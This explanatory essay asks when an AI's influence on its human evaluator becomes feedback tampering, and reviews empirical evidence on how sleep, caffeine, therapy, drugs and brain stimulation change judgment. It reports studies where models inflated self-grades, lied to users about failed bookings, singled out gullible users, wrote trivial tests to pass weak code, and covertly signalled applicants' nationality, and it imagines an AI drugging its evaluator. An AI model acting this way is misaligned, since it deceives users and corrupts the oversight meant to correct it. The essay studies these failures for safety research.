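# Where legitimate influence on a human evaluator ends and tampering begins

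## What does it mean to tamper with the person who judges an AI?

Many AI systems learn from human approval. Developers ask people to rate a system's answers or plans, then adjust the system to produce more of what those people rated highly. The system can get better ratings by doing better work, or by changing the raters so that the same work, or worse work, pleases them more. AI safety researchers call the second method feedback tampering.

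Suppose Dana reviews an AI's research proposals. She is the AI's evaluator, the person its plans and work have to satisfy. A sound argument from the AI might change how she judges. So might a statistics course, a night's sleep, a cup of coffee, months of psychotherapy, an antidepressant, or a brain implant that regulates her mood. The AI might also rewire her brain so that she approves of everything.

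Almost everyone would agree that the rewiring is tampering and the argument is not. The cases between them are harder to classify. Coffee changes Dana's brain chemistry without giving her any reason to think better of a proposal, yet people drink it to work well. A course of study gives her plenty of reasons, but unlike coffee, it may also permanently change her standards.

An influence on Dana is legitimate if her approval is still worth using to guide the AI after the influence has changed how she judges. It is tampering if it changes her approval and makes it worthless as guidance. These definitions identify what is at stake, but they don't give an engineer a test for whether a cup of coffee counts as tampering.

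We can't count every change in Dana's judgment as tampering, and we can't count none. If every change counted, the AI could not explain its proposals, because a successful explanation changes what she thinks of them. It also could not correct a figure she had misread. Her approval would be worth very little, since she would be judging work she did not understand. If no change counted, giving her a drug that makes her like everything would be as fair a way to get a high rating as making a better proposal. A rule against raising her approval fails too, because a sound argument for a good proposal ought to raise it.

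### From wireheading to feedback tampering

An older form of the problem involves no human evaluator. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains, and the rats compulsively stimulated themselves instead of seeking food. By analogy, AI researchers call it wireheading when an agent manipulates the apparatus that measures its reward and neglects the task the reward is meant to encourage.

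In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters do simple tasks and grade their own answers, then used the grades as the training reward. On one-sentence news summaries, one model's reward soon reached about 0.95 out of 1, while its accuracy was about 0.05. When the reward was an outside score instead, accuracy was about 0.20. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. The model still overrated its summaries by about 0.55 when its grades didn't affect the reward, compared with 0.92 when they were the reward.

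To see why the result holds, suppose that inflating the grade always gives a reward of 1 and honest work gives at most *r*, which is less than 1. An agent that works honestly now can still inflate its grade at every later step, so the most reward it can get later is the same as for an agent that inflates from the start. Inflating now therefore beats working honestly now by at least 1 − *r*, however much the agent cares about the future.

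The researcher Abram Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading, and he explains why it is easy in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). A standard reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and reward, predicts the score its scoring rule will produce and acts to make that score large. Tampering with the rule makes the score very large. An agent can instead be designed to score each plan with the current rule and pick the plan that scores best. The current rule judges a plan to alter the rule by its consequences in the world, and such a plan usually scores badly. This removes the motive to tamper without locks or penalties. Demski credits the idea to Daniel Dewey, who described such agents in 2011.

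*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) describes a toy world where the difference between honest work and tampering is easy to compute. An agent earns +1 for each diamond it carries to a goal area and −1 for each rock, but it can flip a switch that changes the reward for rocks to +1. If one diamond and three rocks are available, the agent earns 1 by delivering only the diamond. If it flips the switch and delivers everything, it earns 4 under the altered rule. Under the rule in force when the agent makes its plan, the same delivery scores 1 − 3 = −2, so an agent that plans by that rule leaves the switch alone.

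Nobody can write a formula for a good research proposal, as one can for diamonds and rocks, so any scoring rule will have to refer to what Dana thinks. An agent that aims to satisfy Dana can then leave its own code intact and tamper with Dana instead. This is Demski's hard problem of wireheading: how to make an AI want to satisfy a person without giving it a motive to make that person easy to satisfy. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Scott Garrabrant illustrate the problem with a drug that makes people care about nothing except the drug. An AI that wants to give people what they want could hand it out to make its job easier.

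Everitt and Hutter call the easy problem, in which an agent changes its implemented scoring rule, "reward function tampering". They call the hard problem "feedback tampering", and they note that the two match Demski's. In one example of feedback tampering, an AI invents "hedonium", a drug that makes its users happy and likely to approve of anything. In another, a robot asks its user a loaded question whose answer is bound to be "rocks", because rocks are easier to collect than diamonds. A third example, which they mark as possibly real, is a social network that wears down a user's intellectual integrity until the user likes whatever the site serves.

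Their category is a little wider than the one at issue with Dana, because it includes an AI that forges feedback and leaves the person alone. They describe influence on a person as "inappropriately influencing the user", and the difficulty is deciding which influence is inappropriate. Hedonium plainly is. The loaded question is harder to classify because the person can think about it, and how it differs from an honest question takes some explaining.

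Experimental evidence shows that training on human feedback can push an AI toward tampering with the people who judge it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to report success when a flight booking had failed and the user could not see that it had. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks when a user was considering something harmful but enjoyable in the short run, because users who went ahead gave better ratings later in the conversation. In another experiment, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging their bad habits, and it learned to identify those users while behaving properly with the rest.

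The users were simulated, and their background descriptions contained hints about who was gullible, so the numbers are weak evidence of how often this happens with real people. The experiments also differ in how close they come to Dana's situation. A lie about a booking gives the evaluator false information to judge by but doesn't change her. The bad advice goes further by leading the user into an experience that changes her mood and, with it, her ratings.

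### Letting present Dana judge the plan

Running plans through today's box solved the easy problem. Demski reads Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal, the approval-directed agent, as the same move with a person in place of the box. Such an agent picks actions by how the evaluator, as she is now, would judge them, not by how she will judge them afterwards.

At each step, the agent lists the actions open to it. For each one, it predicts how Dana would rate the action if someone described it to her today and she thought it over at length. It takes the action with the highest predicted rating. If an action would change Dana, the agent ignores how she would rate it after the change.

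Suppose the AI has finished a research proposal and is considering three plans. It could give Dana an honest report, drug her before giving her the report, or offer her a cup of coffee before giving her the report. The ratings below are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| Plan | Rating by Dana now | Rating by Dana afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 7 | 7 |
| Drug, then report | 0 | 10 |
| Coffee, then report | 8 if she welcomes coffee, 5 if she thinks the AI is softening her up | 8 |

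An agent that maximises Dana's later rating drugs her, because she would then give a rating of 10, while the other plans would get 8 and 7. The approval-directed design works as its inventor hoped in this case. The agent does not drug Dana, because it uses the rating she gives the plan today, which is 0, and ignores the rating she would give once drugged.

The result is different for coffee. The agent offers Dana a cup before a long read if she likes the idea, and goes straight to the report if she suspects flattery. Either way, the agent is following Dana's opinion, and the design doesn't establish whether coffee is a legitimate influence. The 8 in the last column doesn't settle the question either, because it could come from a more alert reader who sees merits that a tired one would miss, or from a reader in a better mood who has stopped looking for faults.

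The same reasoning applies to an influence that the AI withholds. Suppose the proposal contains an error that Dana will miss when tired but catch after a coffee, and that catching it lowers her rating to 4. An agent that maximises later approval then has a motive to keep coffee from her and book the review for late in the evening. Present Dana would reject that plan if she knew the reason for the late hour, but her present judgment protects her only against what the plan's description includes.

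The judgment also has to be Dana's *present* one. Suppose an agent instead predicts the rating she will enter next week, whatever state she is in by then. Sober, Dana would give the honest report 7 and the drug 0. Drugged, she would give them 4 and 10. If the agent puts probability *p* on its having drugged her by next week, it expects a rating of 7 − 3*p* for the report and 10*p* for the drug. The drug has the higher expected rating once *p* passes 7/13, a little over one half, so already expecting to drug Dana would give the agent a reason to do it.

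In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned Christiano's idea into a training method and tested it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also reinforces the earlier steps that led to it, so a first step that corrupts the later evaluation gets credit for the high score. Their method instead trains each step only on its own immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. In Dana's case, the act of drugging her would be rewarded according to what she thinks of it beforehand, and the 10 that follows would not reinforce it.

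In one experiment, researchers had a language model write test cases for a program and then write the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which its poor code then passed. With the new training method, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on good tests that the researchers had held back. The researchers found the same pattern in two other settings.

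The protection failed when the researchers set approval by running the plan and scoring the outcome instead of relying on the overseer's foresight. In a loan-approval task, the model went back to covertly signaling the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. Approval has to rest on what the overseer thinks of a plan in advance, because once it depends on how the plan turned out, the agent again gains by shaping whatever process produces the outcome.

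Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their agent still has an incentive to manipulate the source of approval within a single step, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. Drugging Dana and then giving her a report takes two steps, but misleading her with the report itself takes only one, as does winning her over with a trick in how a plan is described. The design therefore protects much better against tampering before the judgment than during it. Tampering through words mostly happens during the judgment, so the line between a sound argument and a manipulative one matters even for an agent that never touches Dana's brain.

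### The learned stand-in

So far Dana has rated every plan herself, which no real person could do. Steven Byrnes, who returned to approval-directed agents in a 2026 post, points out that even one person on an ordinary day considers several plans a second, or millions a year. A capable AI would consider far more, and it would frame them in terms of an internal model that people cannot read. The AI must therefore contain a learned model of Dana's judgment that scores plans in her place. Byrnes, following Demski, sees two difficulties with this.

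The stand-in's scores may differ from the ones the real evaluator would give. Dana has rated many reports and perhaps a few offers of coffee, but never a plan to fit her with an implant. The stand-in will still score the implant, and how an AI that learned from her ratings would treat such unfamiliar cases is a large, separate question. If the stand-in gives the drug a 9 where Dana would have given it a 0, the agent will drug her, even though it has followed the approval-directed procedure correctly at every step.

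Even a perfect copy of Dana's judgment would understand no more than Dana does. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that is trying to invent new nanotechnology and considers a plan in terms its supervisor has never met. A faithful model of the supervisor would have no basis for scoring that plan. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point with AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players first took for a blunder. They think it would be hard or impossible to get such a move from an agent whose foresight has to make sense to its overseer.

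Teaching Dana more would help, but it would also change how she judges. An approval-directed agent that always deferred to Dana as she is today, and never informed her, would avoid one kind of tampering but be limited by what she understands now. To be much use, it needs her to approve of some changes to herself, certainly explanations, and perhaps a course of study or a good night's sleep before a hard review. She can approve of her education in advance without knowing what she will conclude from it, but she then needs some way to tell education from something that only looks like it.

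There is little evidence on how well learned stand-ins perform. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced exact approval with a learned model in one of the DeepMind toy worlds, where an agent can block a camera to collect its reward twice. In the original results, the agent blocked the camera 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time under exact approval. With the best learned model, Heath saw no blocking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, against roughly a million in the original work, so the agent may have had too little practice, and it may have avoided cheating only because it had learned to do very little.

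Byrnes draws on human psychology to explain why he hasn't given up on the idea. Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would greatly value Hugh's praise, and he is clever enough to trick Hugh into thinking him honest. If Alex cared only about Hugh's future opinion, the trick would be a good plan. But while Alex is still considering it, he imagines Hugh finding out and being appalled. He feels that disapproval at once and drops the plan. The imagined Hugh plays the same role as present Dana in the approval-directed design. Byrnes suggests that an innate reward in the human brain drives this sort of pride, and that engineers might one day build something like it into an AI, though he offers no plan for doing so.

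The analogy shows that a capable mind can want someone's approval and still refuse to get it by deceit, but it shares the weaknesses of the stand-in. Alex may be wrong about what Hugh values, and the real Hugh cannot correct him because he never learns of most of the plans Alex considers. Other motives may outweigh Alex's pride. And although the imagined Hugh clearly objects to lying, he may have no view on whether Alex should buy him a good lunch before asking for a reference, so his love of honesty does not settle the coffee problem.

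Dana, or a model of her, therefore needs some way to tell one influence from another, and there are several candidates. Tampering might be influence that bypasses her reason. That would explain the difference between an argument and a drug, but sleep also affects her without going through her reason. Tampering might instead be influence that acts directly on her brain rather than through her senses, but then coffee would be in the same category as the implant. Her consent could be the test, but only with some way to discount consent she gives after the AI has rewired her. The test could also be whether the change can be undone, although education can be as hard to reverse as any of the other influences. Everitt and Hutter suggest looking at what caused the change and whether it serves the user or the agent's objective. On that view, a coffee Dana makes for herself may differ from the same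 coffee made by an AI that expects a kinder review.

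## How far do sleep, caffeine, therapy, medication and brain stimulation change a person's judgment?

We can't apply any of these tests to coffee or an antidepressant without knowing how it affects a person's judgment. Psychologists, economists and doctors have measured the effects of most of the influences on Dana's list, though hardly ever in people who review research.

An influence can change how well Dana separates good proposals from bad ones, or it can make her stricter or more lenient toward all of them. Suppose she reviews 50 good proposals and 50 bad ones. The figures below are invented.

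| Dana's state | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired | 35 | 20 | 55 |
| Rested | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Tired but elated | 45 | 30 | 75 |

After resting, Dana approves the same number of proposals as before, but 82% of them are good, up from 64%, so her approval is a better guide to quality. Elation leads her to approve 20 more proposals than before, and her approval becomes slightly less informative because only 60% of those she approves are good. A researcher who records only how often people approve, or how harshly they punish, can't tell whether they judged better. To find out, the researcher must also vary the quality of what people judge, and few of the experiments below do so.

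### Sleep

Lack of sleep affects mood and self-control. *Sleep loss and emotion* pools the results of 154 experiments with 5,717 people. Every form of sleep loss studied, including short nights and interrupted ones, reduced positive mood. *A meta-analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation on inhibitory control* reports moderate harm to people's ability to hold back a response on two standard laboratory tasks. A reviewer who is in low spirits and acts on her first impression will probably review worse, but neither analysis examined verdicts.

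Some smaller experiments did find that sleep loss changes judgment. Killgore and colleagues, in *The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment* (2007), asked 26 healthy adults whether various actions were appropriate, first when rested and again after 53 hours awake. Sleep loss slowed their answers only on emotionally charged moral dilemmas. It also changed how willing some of them were to accept solutions that went against their own moral beliefs, though people who scored high on emotional intelligence changed less. Because everyone took the rested session first, part of the change may come from having seen such dilemmas before. Two nights without sleep is also far more sleep loss than most reviewers ever experience.

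Milder sleep loss seems to affect moral reasoning less. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* compares how far people rely on moral principles by day and during night work, and reports slightly lower scores at night. An earlier study found a considerably larger drop in military cadets who slept two and a half hours a night for five days, and the cadets who reasoned best when rested declined the most.

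In the most careful recent test, *Nighttime Ethics*, Dickinson (2026) preregistered the hypotheses and had 105 young adults make choices for real money, once between 3 and 5 p.m. and once between 3 and 5 a.m. Their average sleepiness rose from 4.0 in the afternoon to 7.4 at night on a nine-point scale. In one task they could take money from another participant by lying about coin flips, and they did so no more at night than in the afternoon. Their choices also hardly changed in a version of the trolley problem where they decided which other participants would lose their payment.

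They did cheat somewhat more at night when reporting a die roll, where a lie cost only the experimenter money. More of them claimed the top payment of $5, but this is weak evidence because the average claim did not rise significantly and Dickinson had listed top-payment claims as an exploratory measure. In an earlier experiment that restricted people's sleep, Dickinson found robust effects on honesty. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a review of the field, warns that few studies have looked at ethical decisions.

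One well-known finding suggested that tiredness also makes judges harsher. In *Sleepy Punishers Are Harsh Punishers*, Cho and colleagues compared sentences given in US federal courts on the Monday after the clocks go forward, when people have lost an hour of the night, with those given on the Mondays before and after. Sentences on that Monday were about 5% longer, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Switching to Daylight Saving Time May Lead to Harsher Legal Sentences*.

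The finding did not hold up when Spamann (2018) reexamined it in *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?*. The published result came from a different statistical model than the one the original article described, and the described model, which was better in theory, gave no significant effect. The effect also shrank and lost significance once Spamann accounted for judges' choice of whether to impose prison. The original data ran from 1992 to 2003, and Spamann found no sleepy-Monday effect in new data from 2004 to 2016.

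Sleep loss makes people slower, gloomier and more impulsive, but there is no reliable evidence that it biases their verdicts toward yes or no. If Dana is like the people in these experiments, an AI that lets her sleep before a hard review makes her a more capable reviewer but can't count on her being more lenient.

### Breaks and the "hungry judge"

The largest effect in this literature appeared around food breaks. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, studied 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges on Israeli parole boards. The judges took two food breaks a day. The share of requests they granted fell from about 65% to almost zero over each session, then returned to about 65% right after the break. The researchers suggested that making one decision after another had worn the judges out, so they fell back on the easy answer of leaving the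 prisoner where he was.

There are good reasons to doubt that breaks have this effect, which would let an AI gain more by booking Dana's first slot after lunch than by improving its proposal. Psychologists often express an effect as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores, and they call a *d* of 0.8 large. Glöckner (2016) calculated in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that the fall in parole rates corresponds to a *d* of 1.96. When 23 laboratories tested 2,142 people for the kind of mental depletion that was supposed to explain the fall, they found a *d* of 0.04, not significantly different from zero.

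Glöckner then showed how the pattern could arise with a judge whose standards never change. Rulings in a prisoner's favor took 7.4 minutes on average, and rulings against took 5.2. Suppose the judge can roughly guess how long a case will take and doesn't start one that would run into the break. With five minutes left, 12% of the favorable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of the unfavorable ones. About 36% of all requests succeeded. The share of favorable rulings among the cases that still fit is therefore

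(0.36 × 0.12) ÷ (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%.

The longer cases that the judge puts off go first in the next session, which helps to push the rate up after the break.

This argument works only if judges can guess how long a case will take, but Danziger and colleagues reported that the judges did not know the details of upcoming cases. When Glöckner simulated a judge with no foresight, the effect disappeared. A downward slope returned once the simulation dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original team had, and assumed a slight correlation between consecutive rulings.

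Other critics, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last, and they were less likely to win parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained after they controlled for legal representation. But Glöckner notes that they did not report whether it was as steep as before.

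Food and rest may still affect judges, but the reported size of this effect is not credible. Even if it were, we couldn't tell whether the judges made better decisions after lunch or were only more generous, because nobody recorded which prisoners deserved parole.

### Caffeine

The caffeine experiments come closest to what Dana's case requires, because one of them varied the quality of the arguments. In *Caffeine, cognition, and persuasion* (2005), Pearl Martin and colleagues gave people orange juice, either plain or with 3.5 mg of caffeine per kilogram of body weight. For a 70 kg person, that is 245 mg, or roughly two cups of coffee. The participants, who supported voluntary euthanasia, then read an argument against it. Those who had drunk caffeine agreed with the argument more. They also shifted more on abortion, a related subject that the text didn't mention.

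In a second experiment, some participants read strong arguments and others read weak ones. Someone weighing the arguments should find the strong ones more persuasive, while someone whom a drug has simply made agreeable should accept both kinds. Participants weighed what they read with or without caffeine, but those who had caffeine did so more. *Caffeine, Physiological Arousal, and Mood* (Coney, 2010) reports that only the strong arguments changed the caffeine drinkers' attitudes. Martin's team also found that caffeine raised physical arousal, but the amount of arousal did not predict how far people changed their minds.

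*Effects of caffeine on persuasion and attitude change*, a 2007 follow-up by Martin, Hamilton and colleagues, supports this reading. When a second task distracted people from the text, their attitudes did not change, with or without caffeine. Caffeine made people more responsive to an argument only when they had the attention to follow it. The attitudes they formed also held up against later opposing arguments, so an opinion formed on caffeine can outlast the drug.

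Who was speaking still influenced people when they read more closely. *The effects of caffeine consumption* (Martin and Martin, 2006) reports a double-blind experiment in which 72 people read a text attributed to either a majority or a minority. Without caffeine, the majority changed people's opinion on euthanasia, and the minority changed their opinion on the related question of abortion. With caffeine, the majority changed both opinions and the minority changed neither. So if an AI gave Dana coffee and then told her that most experts agreed with its proposal, the coffee might make her more likely to accept the proposal for reasons that have little to do with its merits.

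These results come from one group of researchers, who used the topic of euthanasia each time. For an undergraduate thesis, Coney had 36 students who regularly drank caffeine read arguments for final-year exams at a neighboring college, and caffeine made no difference to their attitudes. The sample was too small to overturn the earlier findings, but the students' heart rates suggested another explanation for those findings. Heart rate rose in the placebo group and fell in the caffeine group, as one might expect if the placebo group was in withdrawal. The earlier experiments might then have compared people in their normal state with people who were missing their coffee. For the many reviewers who habitually drink coffee, withholding the morning cup would then be the intervention, because drinking it would restore their usual judgment.

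Coney also describes an experiment from the early 1970s in which Mintz and Mills gave people caffeine, telling some that it was a painkiller and others that it was a stimulant. Both groups changed their attitudes more than a placebo group did, and the group told it was a painkiller changed the most. People in that group had no explanation for feeling aroused, and seem to have attributed it partly to the persuasive message. If so, caffeine that someone slips into Dana's juice can affect her judgment differently from the same dose in coffee she knows about.

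### Psychotherapy and antidepressants

Therapy and antidepressants work over weeks or months, and researchers have mostly measured their effects on personality. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (Roberts et al., 2017) pooled 207 studies of people in treatment. The studies covered 20,024 participants (Healio, 2017) and lasted 24 weeks on average. Personality traits changed by a *d* of 0.37, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. Emotional stability changed most, followed by extraversion. The type of therapy made little difference to how much people changed.

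Roberts told the University of Illinois that about three months of treatment raised emotional stability by half as much as it normally rises over an adult life. In about 50 of the studies, researchers followed people well past the end of treatment, and the changes seemed to last. Many of the studies only compared patients before and after treatment, which is a weak design because people tend to seek help when they are at their worst, but Roberts and colleagues found similar changes in true experiments. Roberts also warned against exaggerating the result: "You're not taking an introvert and making them into an extravert."

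The antidepressant paroxetine seems to change personality by more than its effect on depression explains. Depressed people describe themselves in gloomier terms, so recovery alone could change how they rate their own personality. In *Personality change during depression treatment* (2009), Tang and colleagues randomly assigned 240 patients with major depression to paroxetine, a placebo or cognitive therapy. Patients on the placebo became much less depressed, by 1.2 standard deviations, but their neuroticism, the tendency toward negative emotions, fell by only 0.18 standard deviations. Patients on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism as placebo patients whose depression had improved by the same amount, and 3.5 times as much change in extraversion.

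Patients on placebo could switch to paroxetine after eight weeks, and the personality scores of those who did then changed much more than they had on the placebo, NIMH's *Effects on Personality May Be Mechanism of Antidepressant Effectiveness* reports. *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms*, another comparison of paroxetine with placebo, shows that the drug's effect on neuroticism remains after controlling for the psychological symptoms of depression and anxiety. In Tang's trial, cognitive therapy, a talking treatment, also changed personality more than the placebo did, but its advantage on neuroticism disappeared after the researchers controlled for improvement in depression.

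The effect may not extend to people who aren't ill. Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits*, gave 80 healthy relatives of depressed patients either a related antidepressant or a placebo for four weeks. Neuroticism did not change significantly. Agreeableness rose slightly, but not significantly once the researchers corrected for the number of traits they had tested. The dose was modest and the trial short, so a smaller effect remains possible.

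*Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* (Weiss, Ginige and colleagues, 2023) compared the two treatments in 59 depressed patients, all of whom also had psychological support. Both groups became less neurotic, less impulsive and more open, with no significant difference between them. In the escitalopram group, the amount of change depended on how much patients had expected the drug to help. No group received only a placebo, so the trial can't separate the effects of the drugs from those of the support and the patients' expectations.

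None of these researchers asked patients to assess anyone's work. If Dana became less anxious, she might stop rejecting sound proposals out of unfounded worry, or she might stop noticing faults that her worry used to help her find. Either change would raise her approval rate, and a personality questionnaire can't show which one had happened.

### Drugs that change how much harm matters

The antidepressant citalopram has shown a more specific effect on moral choices. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), Crockett and colleagues gave it to healthy volunteers and compared it with a placebo and another drug. People on citalopram became more averse to personally harming someone, including in dilemmas where the harm would serve a greater good.

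The team later replaced hypothetical dilemmas with real money and pain. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) had volunteers trade one against the other, for themselves or for another person. In one experiment, 89 people took citalopram or a placebo. Those on citalopram would pay almost twice as much to prevent harm to themselves or others, according to the University of Oxford's *EP researchers find that serotonin and dopamine drugs affect decisions*. In a second experiment with 86 people, the Parkinson's drug levodopa removed people's usual preference in this task for suffering harm themselves over inflicting it on someone else.

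These effects push judgment in particular directions. If one of the AI's proposals involved a painful trial on volunteers, Dana would probably rate it lower if she were taking citalopram, while levodopa might make her less concerned about the volunteers. Citalopram would give the AI no advantage with a proposal that hurt nobody. An antidepressant therefore differs in more than strength from a drug that makes her like everything.

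*Normal Human Variation*, a paper on the ethics of enhancement, cautions against reading too much into the 2010 result because the dilemmas were hypothetical, concerned harm to innocent people, and often had no commonly agreed answer. Where people disagree about the right answer, an experiment can show that a drug changed people's verdicts, but not whether the new verdicts are better or worse.

### Dopamine drugs and brain stimulation

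Doctors have seen larger changes in patients who take dopamine drugs for years. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Weintraub et al., 2010) reports that 13.6% of 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease had at least one problem with gambling, buying, sex or binge eating. The rate was 17.1% among patients on dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine, and 6.9% among the others. The study surveyed patients only once, and doctors may prescribe agonists to different kinds of patients, so the drugs may not explain the whole gap. Most patients on agonists had none of these problems, but a sizable minority wanted things strongly enough to damage their lives.

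Deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver a current to the brain, has similarly uneven effects. *Behavioural Changes after Bilateral Subthalamic Stimulation* (Temel et al., 2006) reviewed reports on 1,398 Parkinson's patients. After the operation, about 8% had become depressed, about 4% had become manic or mildly manic, and fewer than 0.5% were reported to have a changed personality. The illness and changes in medication can also alter mood, and some surgical teams looked harder for behavioural changes than others.

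Stimulation can also change taste. In 2014 Mantione, Figee and Denys described a man whose doctors had implanted electrodes to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. He developed a passion for Johnny Cash, whose music had never meant much to him, and lost it when the stimulation stopped. A single case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that stimulation can change what a person finds good without giving him any new information about it.

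A mood-regulating implant of the kind on Dana's list would detect a change in the brain and respond to it, whereas most stimulators deliver a steady current. *Closed-Loop Neuromodulation in an Individual with Treatment-Resistant Depression* (Scangos et al., 2021) describes such a device. The researchers first mapped one woman's brain activity and found a pattern in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, that accompanied her worst symptoms. When her implant detected that pattern, it stimulated another part of her brain for a few seconds. Her depression lifted within months. In February 2025 US regulators approved a self-adjusting stimulator made by Medtronic, but it is for Parkinson's disease and responds to brain signals linked to movement symptoms.

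One success is weak evidence that such implants control mood reliably. In an earlier trial of ordinary, steady stimulation for depression, Holtzheimer and colleagues (2017) implanted electrodes in 90 patients and left the current off in a third of them. After six months, 20% of the patients with the current on had responded to treatment, against 17% of those with it off. Scangos's device was more precise and fitted to one person's brain. It could relieve despair, but it could not change a specific opinion, such as Dana's view of a particular proposal. The rewiring on her list is still hypothetical.

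### Is a more physical influence a stronger one?

The evidence doesn't support the idea that these influences grow stronger on the way from argument to implant. Cognitive therapy changed patients' personalities more than a placebo pill did, and steady brain stimulation barely did better than no stimulation. In Martin's experiments, the text changed people's minds, and caffeine had no effect on people who were too distracted to follow it. A good argument can take Dana from rejecting a single proposal to approving it in ten minutes, which no drug in these trials has been shown to do.

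The comparison is rough because the researchers measured different things. Nobody can convert a shift in neuroticism into a price for avoiding pain, or either into ratings of a research proposal. Averages also hide the cases that matter most here. A dopamine drug leaves most patients' impulses unchanged but severely disrupts a few patients' lives, and Dana might be one of those few. An AI that could watch her reactions and adjust a dose or a current would not be limited to the average effect. It could search for whatever worked on her, just as the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment identified the users who rewarded bad advice.

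A more useful way to compare these influences is by how they affect a verdict. Sleep and, according to most of the evidence, caffeine improve how well a person follows and weighs a proposal, so they help a good proposal more than a bad one. Citalopram and levodopa change how much weight she gives to one consideration, so whether they help or hurt a proposal depends on whether it involves that consideration. No experiment has tested which kind of effect therapy and long-term antidepressant treatment have.

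That experiment would be simple for questions with known answers. Researchers could have reviewers judge a mix of sound and flawed proposals, with and without the influence, and count the correct and mistaken approvals, as in the table of Dana's reviews. It would not work for questions of value, because there is no list of correct answers. If Dana became less willing to accept harm to volunteers, the researchers would have to judge the change by how it came about.

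## Is tampering whatever bypasses a person's reason?

Dana can look for gaps in an argument, check it against what she knows and reject it. She can't do that with a drug, which changes her mood whether the proposal in front of her is good or bad. This suggests that an influence on Dana is tampering if it changes her judgment without going through her reason.

Philosophers have mostly worked on this idea while trying to define manipulation, and they have found it hard to make precise. If "bypassing reason" means that reason plays no part at all, the standard example is a subliminal advertisement that makes people want a drink. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) points out that such advertisements almost certainly work less well than people imagine, and that such a strict definition would miss most of what we ordinarily call manipulation. For example, it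 would not cover a man who makes his friend feel guilty for disagreeing, because the friend can still think it over.

If "bypassing a person's reason" covers every influence other than rational argument, it includes too much. Few people would call it manipulative to wear a good suit to an interview, though the interviewer learns little from it about how the applicant dresses on other days. Frightening pictures of the effects of smoking aren't obviously manipulative either, though smokers may learn nothing new from them.

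### Hidden influence, tricks and bad reasons

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits framing effects well. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if told that 90% of patients survive it than if told that 10% die, and a patient may never notice that the wording mattered. The definition is less suited to nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which can also be manipulative but are hard to miss.

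Secrecy doesn't explain why Dana's approval is useless either. If the AI told her it had just put a euphoric drug in her tea, she could sensibly postpone the review. But if the drug were so strong that she no longer cared to postpone it, her ratings would be as useless as if the AI had never told her.

Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trick. In a 1996 paper, Noggle defined it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation. The model case is Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. Noggle has since developed a theory called *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). The usual objection to trickery accounts is that people can manipulate others through charm or nagging without tricking them.

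A case from the philosopher Thomas Douglas is more relevant to Dana. *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* (Douglas 2024) imagines a devious neuroscientist who secretly alters someone's beliefs by brain stimulation. On Noggle's view, this may count as manipulation only if the resulting belief is false, irrational or otherwise open to criticism. Suppose the AI has written an excellent proposal and stimulates Dana's brain until she believes it is excellent. Her belief is true, but the stimulation would have convinced her just as firmly if the proposal were terrible, so her approval is no evidence of the proposal's quality.

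Moti Gorin and Massimo Renzo come closer to identifying this fault. For Gorin, manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. For Renzo, the manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such theories need to specify which kind of reason counts, since there are many, including moral, prudential, objective and subjective ones. Dana's job mostly settles this, because she needs to respond to the reasons that make a proposal good or bad. It doesn't settle what to do when people disagree about those reasons, as they might over a trial that hurts volunteers.

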